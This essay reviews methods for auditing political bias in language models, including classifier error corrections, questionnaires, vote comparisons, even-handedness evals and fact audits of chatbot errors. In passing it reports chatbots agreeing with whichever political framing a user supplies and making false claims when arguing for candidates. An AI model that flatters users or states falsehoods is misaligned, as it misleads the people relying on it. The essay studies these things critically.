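*Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, July 2026) studied whether models' inventions lean politically, and used software to assign all its sentence-level labels. The study drew on 21,727 US political news articles from QBias, a collection with left, centre or right ratings from the media-rating company AllSides. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and GPT-4o-mini then answered the question using only the article. All four models are small and well behind current ones.

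Another model, ANAH-v2, compared each sentence of the answers with the article and flagged those that the article contradicted or did not support. The team called these hallucinations. For articles rated left or right, a classifier then labelled each flagged sentence as left or right. The team had trained the classifier on equal numbers of left and right articles from QBias.

| Model | Sentences flagged | Flagged sentences labelled left | Same, right-leaning articles only |
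|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| **All four** | | **67.5%** | **63.2%** |

The team tested these shares against an even split and found that chance could not explain the difference. The result for right-leaning articles matters most to their argument, because a model that only extended its source's slant should have added mostly right-leaning material to those articles.

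Wang and colleagues also tested whether the lean grows when a model is unsure. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which averaged 0.64 in flagged sentences and 0.32 in supported ones. The higher entropy in flagged sentences fits Kalai and colleagues' account of falsehoods as guesses.

Among the flagged sentences, each extra unit of entropy multiplied the odds of a left label by 2.32 for DeepSeek and 1.47 for Llama. For Mistral the figure was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.02), so there was no clear relationship. OpenAI reveals too few of GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for a useful estimate. The team concludes that DeepSeek and Llama lean left more when uncertainty is high, while Mistral leans left regardless.

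A full unit of entropy is a large change, though, since supported and flagged sentences differ by only 0.32. An increase of that size would raise the odds of a left label by only about 30% for DeepSeek and 13% for Llama. Uncertainty therefore explains little of the skew, even if the classifier's labels are right.

These labels record whether the article supports a sentence, so a flagged sentence may still be true. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) reports that QBias texts average only 66 words. Wang and colleagues' sample text, about the basketball player Brittney Griner's detention in Russia, breaks off mid-sentence. If a model correctly supplied a fact from the rest of the story, the labels would count it as a hallucination.

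A left label means that a sentence resembles text rated left, not that believing it would make a reader think better of the left. *Qbias* (2023) describes the AllSides ratings as expert labels for each article, while *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) cautions that they describe the outlet more than the single article. If so, the classifier may have partly learned the outlets' house styles.

### How a classifier can create the skew

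Suppose the flagged sentences really divide evenly, 100 left and 100 right, and the classifier recognises 92% of the left ones and 57% of the right ones. It will label 92 left sentences correctly and mislabel 43 right sentences as left. That makes 135 left labels out of 200, or 67.5%, which is exactly the study's overall figure.

Such a classifier would also match the study's reported macro-F1 of 0.74. The F1 score for one side is twice the number of correct labels for that side, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors. With 43 + 8 = 51 errors, F1 is 184/235 = 0.78 for the left and 114/165 = 0.69 for the right. Their average, the macro-F1, is 0.74. Macro-F1 alone can't show whether a classifier's errors are balanced.

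Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. Let θ be the true share of left sentences, p the share that the classifier labels left, and q_L and q_R the shares of left and right sentences that it recognises. The left labels consist of left sentences that it recognises and right sentences that it gets wrong:

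p = q_L × θ + (1 − q_R) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q_R − 1) / (q_L + q_R − 1).

With the invented figures, θ = (0.675 + 0.57 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.57 − 1) = 0.50. If the two recognition rates add up to little more than 1, the classifier is barely better than guessing. The correction then becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

Wang and colleagues measured the two rates on whole articles, and the results support their conclusion. On 1,446 articles kept out of training, the classifier recognised 77% of the left ones and 70% of the right ones. It labelled 53.4% of this balanced set left, far below 67.5%. If these rates also hold for sentences, correcting for them raises the estimated left share from 67.5% to about 80%.

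| Left recognised | Right recognised | True left share, all flagged sentences | True left share, right-leaning articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (measured on articles) | 70% (measured on articles) | 80% | 71% |
| 74% (invented) | 74% (invented) | 86% | 78% |
| 92% (invented) | 57% (invented) | 50% | 41% |

The team argues that random errors by the classifier make its finding conservative. Rearranging the formula shows when this is true:

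p − ½ = (q_L − q_R)/2 + (q_L + q_R − 1) × (θ − ½).

If the classifier is equally good at recognising both sides, the first term is zero and the second makes any real lean look closer to an even split. The argument then holds, as in the middle row of the table. It also holds for the rates measured on articles, because this shrinkage outweighs the small difference between 77% and 70%. It fails if the classifier is much better at recognising the left. A gap of 35 percentage points would produce the whole skew even if the true split were even. Wang and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out unequal accuracy.

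### From articles to sentences

It is unclear whether the classifier works as well on single sentences, because the team reports no accuracy for them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which applies the same correction to a commercial AI system, notes that accuracy measured on one kind of unit can't properly correct labels on another. The classifier was trained on headlines joined to short texts, while a flagged sentence has no headline and fewer clues. Volf and Simko found that classifiers of political leaning do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on.

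Many sentences may also have no lean. "The committee will meet again on Tuesday" favours neither side, but this classifier can only label it left or right. If it tends to label neutral sentences left, it will find a left lean in almost any text. Wang and colleagues chose two labels because adding a centre category lowered macro-F1 to 0.62, which suggests that neutral text is hard to recognise.

The published figures imply that about 70% of flagged sentences from left-leaning articles received a left label, compared with 63% from right-leaning ones. For whole articles, the figures were 77% and 30%. The gap could be much smaller for sentences because what models add hardly depends on the article, or because the classifier can hardly tell left from right in a single sentence. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

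The agreement among the four models does not rule out a biased classifier either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models agree because of a common cause, probably English-language training text. But the same classifier processed all four models' sentences, so a bias in it would affect them all.

The flagging step adds another uncertainty. The team reports that ANAH-v2 is about 90% accurate, but doesn't give separate figures for supported and unsupported sentences in political news. If ANAH-v2 wrongly flagged 5% of supported sentences, about 60% of the sentences it flagged in GPT-4o-mini's answers would be false alarms. The reported lean would then partly describe sentences that the article supported.

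A classifier's errors can lean left or right. The classifier in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) was better at recognising right-leaning texts, so it would tend to understate a left lean. The direction of the errors may also depend on the topic. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Mao and Cambria had four models label news articles as left, centre or right. All four models' errors leaned right on articles about elections, while three models' errors leaned left on articles about race.

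Their scoring may account for part of that pattern. As they describe it, calling a right-wing article "centre" counts as a leftward error, but calling a left-wing article "centre" doesn't count as a rightward one. A model that called everything "centre" would therefore seem to lean left. Gemini, which overused "centre" most, also had the strongest leftward score on race.

### Checks that would settle it

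The finding could still be true even though the classifier may be tilted. If the classifier is as accurate on sentences as on articles, the real lean is larger than reported. A little extra labelling could show whether the classifier is tilted or equally accurate on both.

The most direct check is to measure the classifier's accuracy on single sentences, separately for each side. With about 300 human-labelled sentences from each side, and a classifier that correctly labels three-quarters of each set, the corrected left share would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 50% from 80%. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports its classifier's accuracy for each label. The final confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the accuracy figures, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The human-labelled sentences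 should cover the same topics as the flagged ones, and should include neutral sentences to show how the classifier labels those.

Another check needs no human labels. The evaluator runs the classifier on the supported sentences in the same answers and compares their labels with those of the flagged sentences, separately for left-leaning and right-leaning articles. If 63% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles also get a left label, the lean is not specific to the flagged sentences. It could come from the classifier or from a slant in which facts the models repeat. If the figure is 35%, a general tendency to label sentences left can't explain the result.

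People on the political left and right should also rate a sample of sentences without knowing which model wrote them, which outlet published the article or what label the classifier gave. They should judge separately whether each sentence is true and which side it would help, with "neither" as a possible answer to the second question. Where the two groups agree, the label is unlikely to reflect the raters' own politics. Their answers would also show how many of the flagged sentences are false. Without that number, the study's result can't count as a directional bias in falsehoods.

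## What political audits measure

Most published audits of political bias in language models measure slant in the models' opinions, votes, tone or willingness to help. They don't check whether the models' statements are true. A model can have a slant even if its false statements don't favor one side, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose two models each make 40 factual errors on the same mirrored questions. The first argues for a higher minimum wage whenever a user raises the subject, and takes the left's side on most other issues, but 20 of its errors favour the left and 20 favour the right. The second never takes a position and gives each side an equally long and polite paragraph, but it understates how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and overstates how many people it would lift out of poverty. Of its 40 errors, 32 favour the left. An audit of opinions would find bias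 only in the first model, while an audit of false statements would find it only in the second.

| What an audit records | Can it detect skewed falsehoods? |
|---|---|
| Agreement with political opinions | No, because opinions have no answer key |
| Votes for or against motions | No, because a vote is neither true nor false |
| Treatment of requests from opposite sides | Only if someone also checks the facts in both answers |
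| Tone and conduct, scored by a rubric | Only if the rubric includes accuracy |
| Slant that readers perceive | No, because readers may miss a false statement or object to a true one |
| Factual errors | Only if someone also records which side each error favours |

### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The respondent picks one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website calculates an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. Researchers who give the test to language models usually find that they score on the libertarian left.

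In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores depend on how the questions are asked. They tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, instructions and answer format. The larger models leaned libertarian-left on average, but changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

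The order of the options can matter far more. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, so it looks distinctly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on the statements. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the options and their labels in some runs and averaged the results. This removes the false lean, but it also puts any model that answers without regard to the statements at the centre. The smallest Gemma model ended up there. About four-fifths of its answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", but they pointed left and right equally often and cancelled out.

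Moderate wording can also hide a lean. When the team told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, it took mostly the same sides on economic statements but expressed them more mildly. Its share of strong answers fell from 61% to 21%, while its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt about what the scores mean. They further trained four small models on four political datasets and four neutral ones, then compared each trained model's scores with the original's. Their published percentages imply that political text significantly changed a score in 24 of 32 comparisons, and neutral text in 26 of 32. Reading neutral text doesn't change people's politics, so the test seems to measure something besides political opinion. Rewording the prompt also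 changed many scores, while settings such as temperature had little effect.

Debevc and colleagues partly answer this objection by averaging over many prompts. The leftward lean remained after averaging and was more consistent in larger models, so one unlucky wording can't explain it. But a model's exact position on the compass means little, and a position near the centre may mean nothing.

Models' stances on particular issues are also only partly stable. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes, using five prompting methods. The models kept the same stance throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language had the largest effect, and models tended to support the country whose language the prompt used. An audit in one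 language could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt's language for a fixed bias toward one country.

Some researchers use statements from real elections instead. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that tested several leading models in February and March 2026 on statements from Danish candidate tests, which are quizzes that match voters with politicians. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. Using local statements makes the result more relevant to Danish voters, but most of the statements are still matters of opinion.

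A questionnaire can include a factual claim without testing whether answers are true. The Political Compass, for example, has a statement about astrology, but it scores the response as a political position rather than as right or wrong.

### Comparisons with real votes

Parliamentary records contain many more political questions than a questionnaire, and the questions are already written. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They asked models to vote for or against each motion, or to abstain in the Spanish case, and compared the answers with the parties' recorded votes.

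In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing and far-right ones. The team also used experts' ratings of the parties to estimate where the models stood on economic and cultural issues. In the Netherlands, the models were centre-left on economics, but on cultural issues they were closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties than to the progressive ones.

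A tendency to vote yes could produce some of this agreement. Suppose a left-wing party supports 70% of motions and a right-wing party 40%. A model that votes for every motion will agree with the first party 70% of the time and the second 40%, regardless of the motions' content. Chen and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, and the overall pattern remained, though smaller models sometimes changed their votes. This doesn't rule out a tendency to vote yes, because a model can vote yes under every paraphrase.

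A second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the motion the same and changing only the party named as its author. Each party's score is the change in the share of motions the model supports when that party is named. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named and 520 with one party named, that party's score is −8 percentage points. A general tendency to agree would affect every party's score alike. Chen and colleagues found the clearest drops for right-wing parties, including the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three countries, but some other models did not. All the models were old by the time the study appeared in January 2026, so the results may not hold for current chatbots.

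These votes can't show whether a model's false statements favor one side. The team even removed each motion's introduction, where proposers argue their case, and kept only the proposed action. But an evaluator could adapt the second experiment by replacing the motions with factual claims. A model that accepts a false claim more readily when it comes from one party would be holding the two sides to different standards.

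### Requests from opposite sides

People often use chatbots for help with political tasks, such as drafting a speech, rather than to ask for the model's own view. Anthropic uses a method it calls Paired Prompts to test whether its models help both sides equally, and it published an automated version in November 2025. In one pair, the model must argue first that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. The full test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*.

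A language model grades the answers. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether both requests get equally detailed and engaged answers. The test also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the grader, so it could have favoured Claude unintentionally. To check this, the company had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but avoided the request. A second grader helps check for favouritism, but it doesn't settle what the test should measure. Anthropic acknowledged that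 there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that helps only the left gets the same score as one that helps only the right. The score also doesn't measure accuracy. Two essays on the Affordable Care Act can be equally long, fluent and committed even if one relies on invented figures.

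In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for subtler differences in treatment. They prompt models to take positive and negative positions on 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and gave a short, qualified critique instead. It listed ten kinds of harm when asked for the same attack on Christianity.

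The study uses two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model reads both answers together and looks for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques. Many of these techniques don't require false statements. For example, "His speech was received well, but it included controversial claims" leaves a different impression than the same two facts in reverse order, though both versions are accurate. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful, and the study averages the ratings.

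The second score does not measure consistency, despite its name. A model that fully helps the left and always refuses the right would get the same average as one that partly helps everybody. The first score does compare the two sides, but even an unbiased model would not necessarily get 100%. Obama and Reagan had different records, so accurate criticism of them should differ. The score has no plus or minus sign, so such differences all lower it instead of canceling out over the 50 pairs.

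Phan and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, to treat the two sides alike. During training, a judge compared the framing of each answer with that of a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and gave the highest reward for a position midway between them. The model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 21% to 62%, above every leading model in the study, and its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%.

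This could teach a model to compromise on questions where one side is right. Phan and colleagues reply that their method targets only the contested gap between left and right framings and leaves consensus positions alone. If the left and right examples are both accurate and differ only in emphasis, their midpoint should be accurate too, but if one contains a falsehood, the midpoint may be partly false. The researchers also acknowledge that any imbalance between the examples carries over into what the model learns to treat as balanced.

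### Rubrics for tone and conduct

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, scores single answers instead of comparing pairs. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written from five political perspectives, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. A language model checks each answer for five faults:

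- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. The company's summary, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, describes the models as nearly objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones.

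The list of faults does not include false statements. If a user asks whether crime rose under a left-wing mayor, an answer that politely gives the wrong figure commits none of the five faults, while an accurate answer that ends with the model's opinion of the mayor commits one. The test also leaves out web search, because searching involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. This makes the results easier to interpret but excludes falsehoods that chatbots find online, such as Wedgewood Polls' invented numbers.

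OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real-world answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that are. If only one answer in a thousand concerned a disputed political question, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. Particle.news reports that researchers have asked for independent replication.

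### Slant that readers perceive

In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed models' answers to political questions to a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans and asked them whether the answers seemed slanted. One of the researchers, Justin Grimmer, summed up the result in Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* by saying that "the models look left-slanted to users by default".

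Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an answer on the death penalty that users saw as left-leaning. It argued that abolition promotes fairness, and its slant came from leaving out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, not from a false statement. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and better. People preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position.

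Readers' perceptions of slant are a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Readers may see an accurate but unwelcome statistic as slanted and overlook a false one in a calmly worded paragraph. Andrew Hall, another of the researchers, points out that most political questions have no known true answer, because the answers depend on people's values as well as the facts. For those questions, readers' impressions are reasonable evidence of slant, but factual claims still need to be checked.

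In June 2026, The Washington Post reused the study's questions on newer models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that each of six models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and that a reporter recorded whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The counts below are based on an assumed total of 30 questions, which fits the published percentages listed in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

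| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 2 | 7 |
| Gab's Arya | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 | 28 |

Schaul notes that even Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones, by 12 to 10. A fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least that unevenly 83% of the time, so the test doesn't show that Grok leans left. The Post asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable, but repeating the questions can't make up for having only 30 of them.

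Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. A tight word limit could well push a model toward a single position, but it doesn't make balance impossible, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words on 28 of the 30 questions. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings for its model, and Google could not reproduce the two one-sided answers from Gemini.

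An answer that presents both sides may also not always be the ideal. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* argues that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory for resources. When a question depends on facts, giving both sides equal space can make a false claim look as well supported as a true one.

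### Why the audits disagree about the same model

Four of the Post's models also appear in Phan and colleagues' study, which includes newer results on Anthropic's even-handedness test.

| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment Consistency | Only left-leaning answers | Only right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% | 80% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33% | 70% | 7% |
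| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% | 40% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 is nearly the most even-handed of the four models, yet it gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test. These results can both be right if the model readily argues for either side on request but argues for the left when a user just asks a question.

Grok 4.3 shows the reverse pattern, with the lowest even-handedness score but one-sided answers that divide almost evenly between left and right. A model that sides with the left on some issues and the right on others would produce this combination, because it would treat the two sides unequally on each issue while its positions roughly cancelled out overall. A model's answers in the Post's test about the death penalty or taxes therefore show little about how it will respond to a request for a speech, and neither the answers nor the speech shows whether its facts are correct.

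A company can easily choose the most flattering of these measures. For GPT-5.5, people can cite 90% to argue that it is neutral or 80% to argue that it is biased. Neither figure is evidence about which political side, if any, the model's false statements favor.

### Fact audits

Unlike these tests of slant, Forum AI's May 2026 audit also checks facts. *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts. The company worked with former officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both parties to define good answers. It then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

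| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of failures of neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left about 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25% | Left about 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41% | Left about 13 times as often as right |
| Grok | 43% | Right about 4 times as often as left |

Of the lapses in neutrality on election questions that favored one side, all of Claude's leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. Factual errors were also more common on these questions, and nearly 52% of Grok's election answers contained at least one, The Star reports.

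The audit reports errors and slant side by side, but its published results do not include the direction of the errors. Inferring that direction from a chatbot's slant is risky. ChatGPT, for example, made the fewest errors, but its failures of neutrality were the most one-sided.

A chatbot's overall rates of error and political lean are little guide to whether its errors favour one side. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 contain an error and 240 lean left. Anywhere from 0 to 240 answers could do both. If error and lean were unrelated, about 72 would. Even in those 72 answers, the error might favour the right, for example if the chatbot argues for a left-wing policy but overstates its cost.

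Forum AI's own examples show how much the direction of errors can vary:

- Claude attributed two quotes about Democrats' use of social media to Raúl Grijalva, a Democratic congressman who had died months earlier. They came from Adelita Grijalva, also a Democrat, so the error favours neither party.
- Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65% to 67% in 2026, when the approved average was about 22%. Someone could use the false figure to attack the law or to argue for more generous subsidies.
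- Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made childcare in the US look more expensive relative to other countries than it is. This helps the case for public funding, so an evaluator might score it as favouring the left.

A test for directional bias needs evidence like the childcare errors, but one example selected by Forum AI can't establish a tendency. An evaluator would have to score every error in the audit by the same rule and compare the split between directions with a suitable baseline.

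The audit probably contains enough errors to test for directional bias. Its percentages imply about 280 answers with errors from ChatGPT, 780 from Gemini, 1,290 from Claude and 1,350 from Grok. Detecting a 60:40 split takes about 194 errors that favour one side or the other. If one in five of these answers had such an error, Claude and Grok would each have enough, with more than 250. Gemini would fall a little short with about 155, and ChatGPT would have only about 55.

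Forum AI compared source quality with accuracy and reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain factual errors. Claude, for instance, had the best average source quality but made an error in four out of ten answers. A similar comparison of errors and slant would show whether left-leaning answers tend to contain errors that favour the left.

Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, argues that outside assessment is important because AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework." But Forum AI used its own AI judges, and Anthropic said it would welcome a look at the underlying data. Releasing the data would let others check the judges. The judges' ratings differ from the experts' consensus 14% of the time, and the published figure doesn't show whether those differences lean to one side. A tendency to label everything left-leaning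 can't fully explain the results, though, because the same judges rated Grok as right-leaning.

The audit also shows why a test for slant needs more than one framing. Forum AI gave the chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. If Forum AI had used only the second statement, ChatGPT would have looked left-leaning, although it was agreeing with the user.

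Other fact audits each record part of what a test for direction needs. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes how six chatbots answered 2,100 questions about same-day news across six regions and languages. Many chatbots averaged above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy differed between regions. Breaking down accuracy by region can show who gets worse information, but not which political side the errors favour. The Just Facts study assigns a political side to each error but doesn't measure the answers' slant. Wang and colleagues' *Directional Hallucinations* labels the same sentences for direction and for whether the source article supports them, but not for whether they are true.

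### The US rules on purchased AI

The difference between slant and skewed falsehoods also matters for US government contracts. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sets out two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The second principle also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

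The order covers only government purchases, but it could also influence the chatbots that the public uses if companies sell similar models to the government and the public. Schaul reports fears among Democrats that AI would start to lean right. The tests showed little sign of that. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly with Washington's politics. In the Post's June 2026 test, most models still leaned left.

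A model could pass common tests of accuracy and even-handedness and still have a directional bias. Suppose it gets 2% of factual questions wrong, always in favor of the same party, and gives both parties equal help with their speeches. It would score 98% on accuracy and 100% on even-handedness, so a buyer who saw only those two scores would have no reason for concern.

Skewed errors would not by themselves show that a developer had broken the neutrality principle. That principle forbids partisan judgements that a developer builds in on purpose, but a skew can come from training text that nobody chose for its politics. The truth-seeking principle fits better because it concerns the model's answers, not the developer's intentions. To apply it to directional bias, an agency would have to ask vendors how many errors their models make and which side those errors favour.

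## When one side's claims are false more often

A skew in a model's errors may result from the false claims in circulation rather than from a bias in the model. If more false claims circulate on one side of politics, a model that picks up falsehoods without regard to politics will still pick up more from that side.

Suppose 1,000 false political claims are in circulation, 700 that favour the right and 300 that favour the left. A model that repeats 10% of the claims on each side makes 70 errors that favour the right and 30 that favour the left. A second model that makes 50 errors in each direction must repeat about 7% of the false claims that favour the right and 17% of those that favour the left, so it is more than twice as likely to repeat a false claim that favours the left as one that favours the right.

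If an unbiased model is one that is equally likely to repeat any false claim, the first model has no directional bias, and the second leans left even though its errors are evenly split. But the first model's users still receive more than twice as many falsehoods favouring the right as favouring the left, which could move opinion as much as a biased model would. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both the share of each side's false claims that the model repeats and how the errors that users receive are split between the sides. Mirrored questions help with the first measurement, and a random sample of real conversations gives the second.

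The objection is fair, but it excuses less than it may seem to. Developers choose and filter training text, so a model doesn't have to repeat a fixed share of whatever circulates. The objection also depends on a count of false claims made independently of the model. Anyone making that count for a whole country's politics has to decide who checks the claims, and whether a rumour posted a million times counts once or a million times. The same reasoning also applies to either side, since a model's left-leaning errors on a topic could equally reflect an excess of left-leaning falsehoods about it.

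### Chatbots that argue for candidates

The best-known evidence of a difference between the sides comes from persuasion experiments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for randomly assigned candidates. In the United States, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. In Canada, the chatbots supported the Liberal Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, the centrist liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In their standard instructions, the researchers told every chatbot to be "fact-based".

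The team measured accuracy with Sonar Huge, a Perplexity language model that can search the web. It scored the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and explained each score. The US analysis covers 8,134 messages. A message can contain several claims mixed with opinion, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the claims were false.

Over a whole US conversation, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The estimates below follow from the team's regression coefficients, and rounding may make the gaps look a point off.

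| Experiment | Chatbot for the left-leaning candidate | Chatbot for the right-leaning candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, first message | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| US, fourth message | 92 | 83 | 9 |
| Canada, standard instructions | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| Canada, told to avoid facts | 80 | 72 | 7 |
| Poland, standard instructions | 82 | 75 | 6 |
| Poland, told to avoid facts | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Poland, arguments not tailored to the voter | 83 | 71 | 12 |

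The right-leaning candidate's chatbot was less accurate in every row, but the gap varies widely. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by two of the study's referees, write that claims for right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries. That describes the US result well, but not Canada's gap of 2 points out of 100.

In a fourth experiment, chatbots argued for or against legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts. The median score was 90, and the two sides differed by about one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

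After a referee asked whether other models would behave the same way, the team had 12 more models, including versions of Llama, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, write a first reply to the opening text of 400 participants. The models' average scores ranged from 38 to 62, and across the models the pro-Trump replies scored about 49 points lower than the pro-Harris ones. The US gap was widest in the first message, so 49 points probably overstates the difference over a full conversation. But because the gap appeared across the models, a quirk of one model can't explain it.

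In one sense, these errors lean right, because the experiment gave each side the same number of chatbot advocates and the falsehoods of those arguing for Trump mostly favour him. A Trump supporter could reasonably call the same result a bias against the right, because the models made that side's case less reliably. Both descriptions are compatible with the left-leaning errors in the Just Facts quiz, which asked models to state facts rather than argue for an assigned side.

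### What the accuracy score measures

The published examples suggest that the score mixes falsehood with slant. A pro-Harris passage praising her transparency received 0, with the explanation that it was subjective and heavily biased, "making it difficult to assess its factual accuracy". That difficulty is a reason to give no score. A pro-Trump passage crediting his tax reforms with economic growth received 25, partly for a biased selection of facts that left out trends from the Obama years. Another, about a Las Vegas mother whose son benefited from a school voucher, received 20, partly for presenting a one-sided view. The explanation doesn't address whether the mother exists.

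Some low scores do reflect factual errors. A pro-Harris passage received 25 for saying that she supported Medicare for All, a position she had dropped by 2024. But another pro-Harris passage, which compared the Affordable Care Act to a safety net, received 90, and the checker treated its emotional appeals as harmless. These examples can't show whether the checker was stricter with one side overall, because the team picked them.

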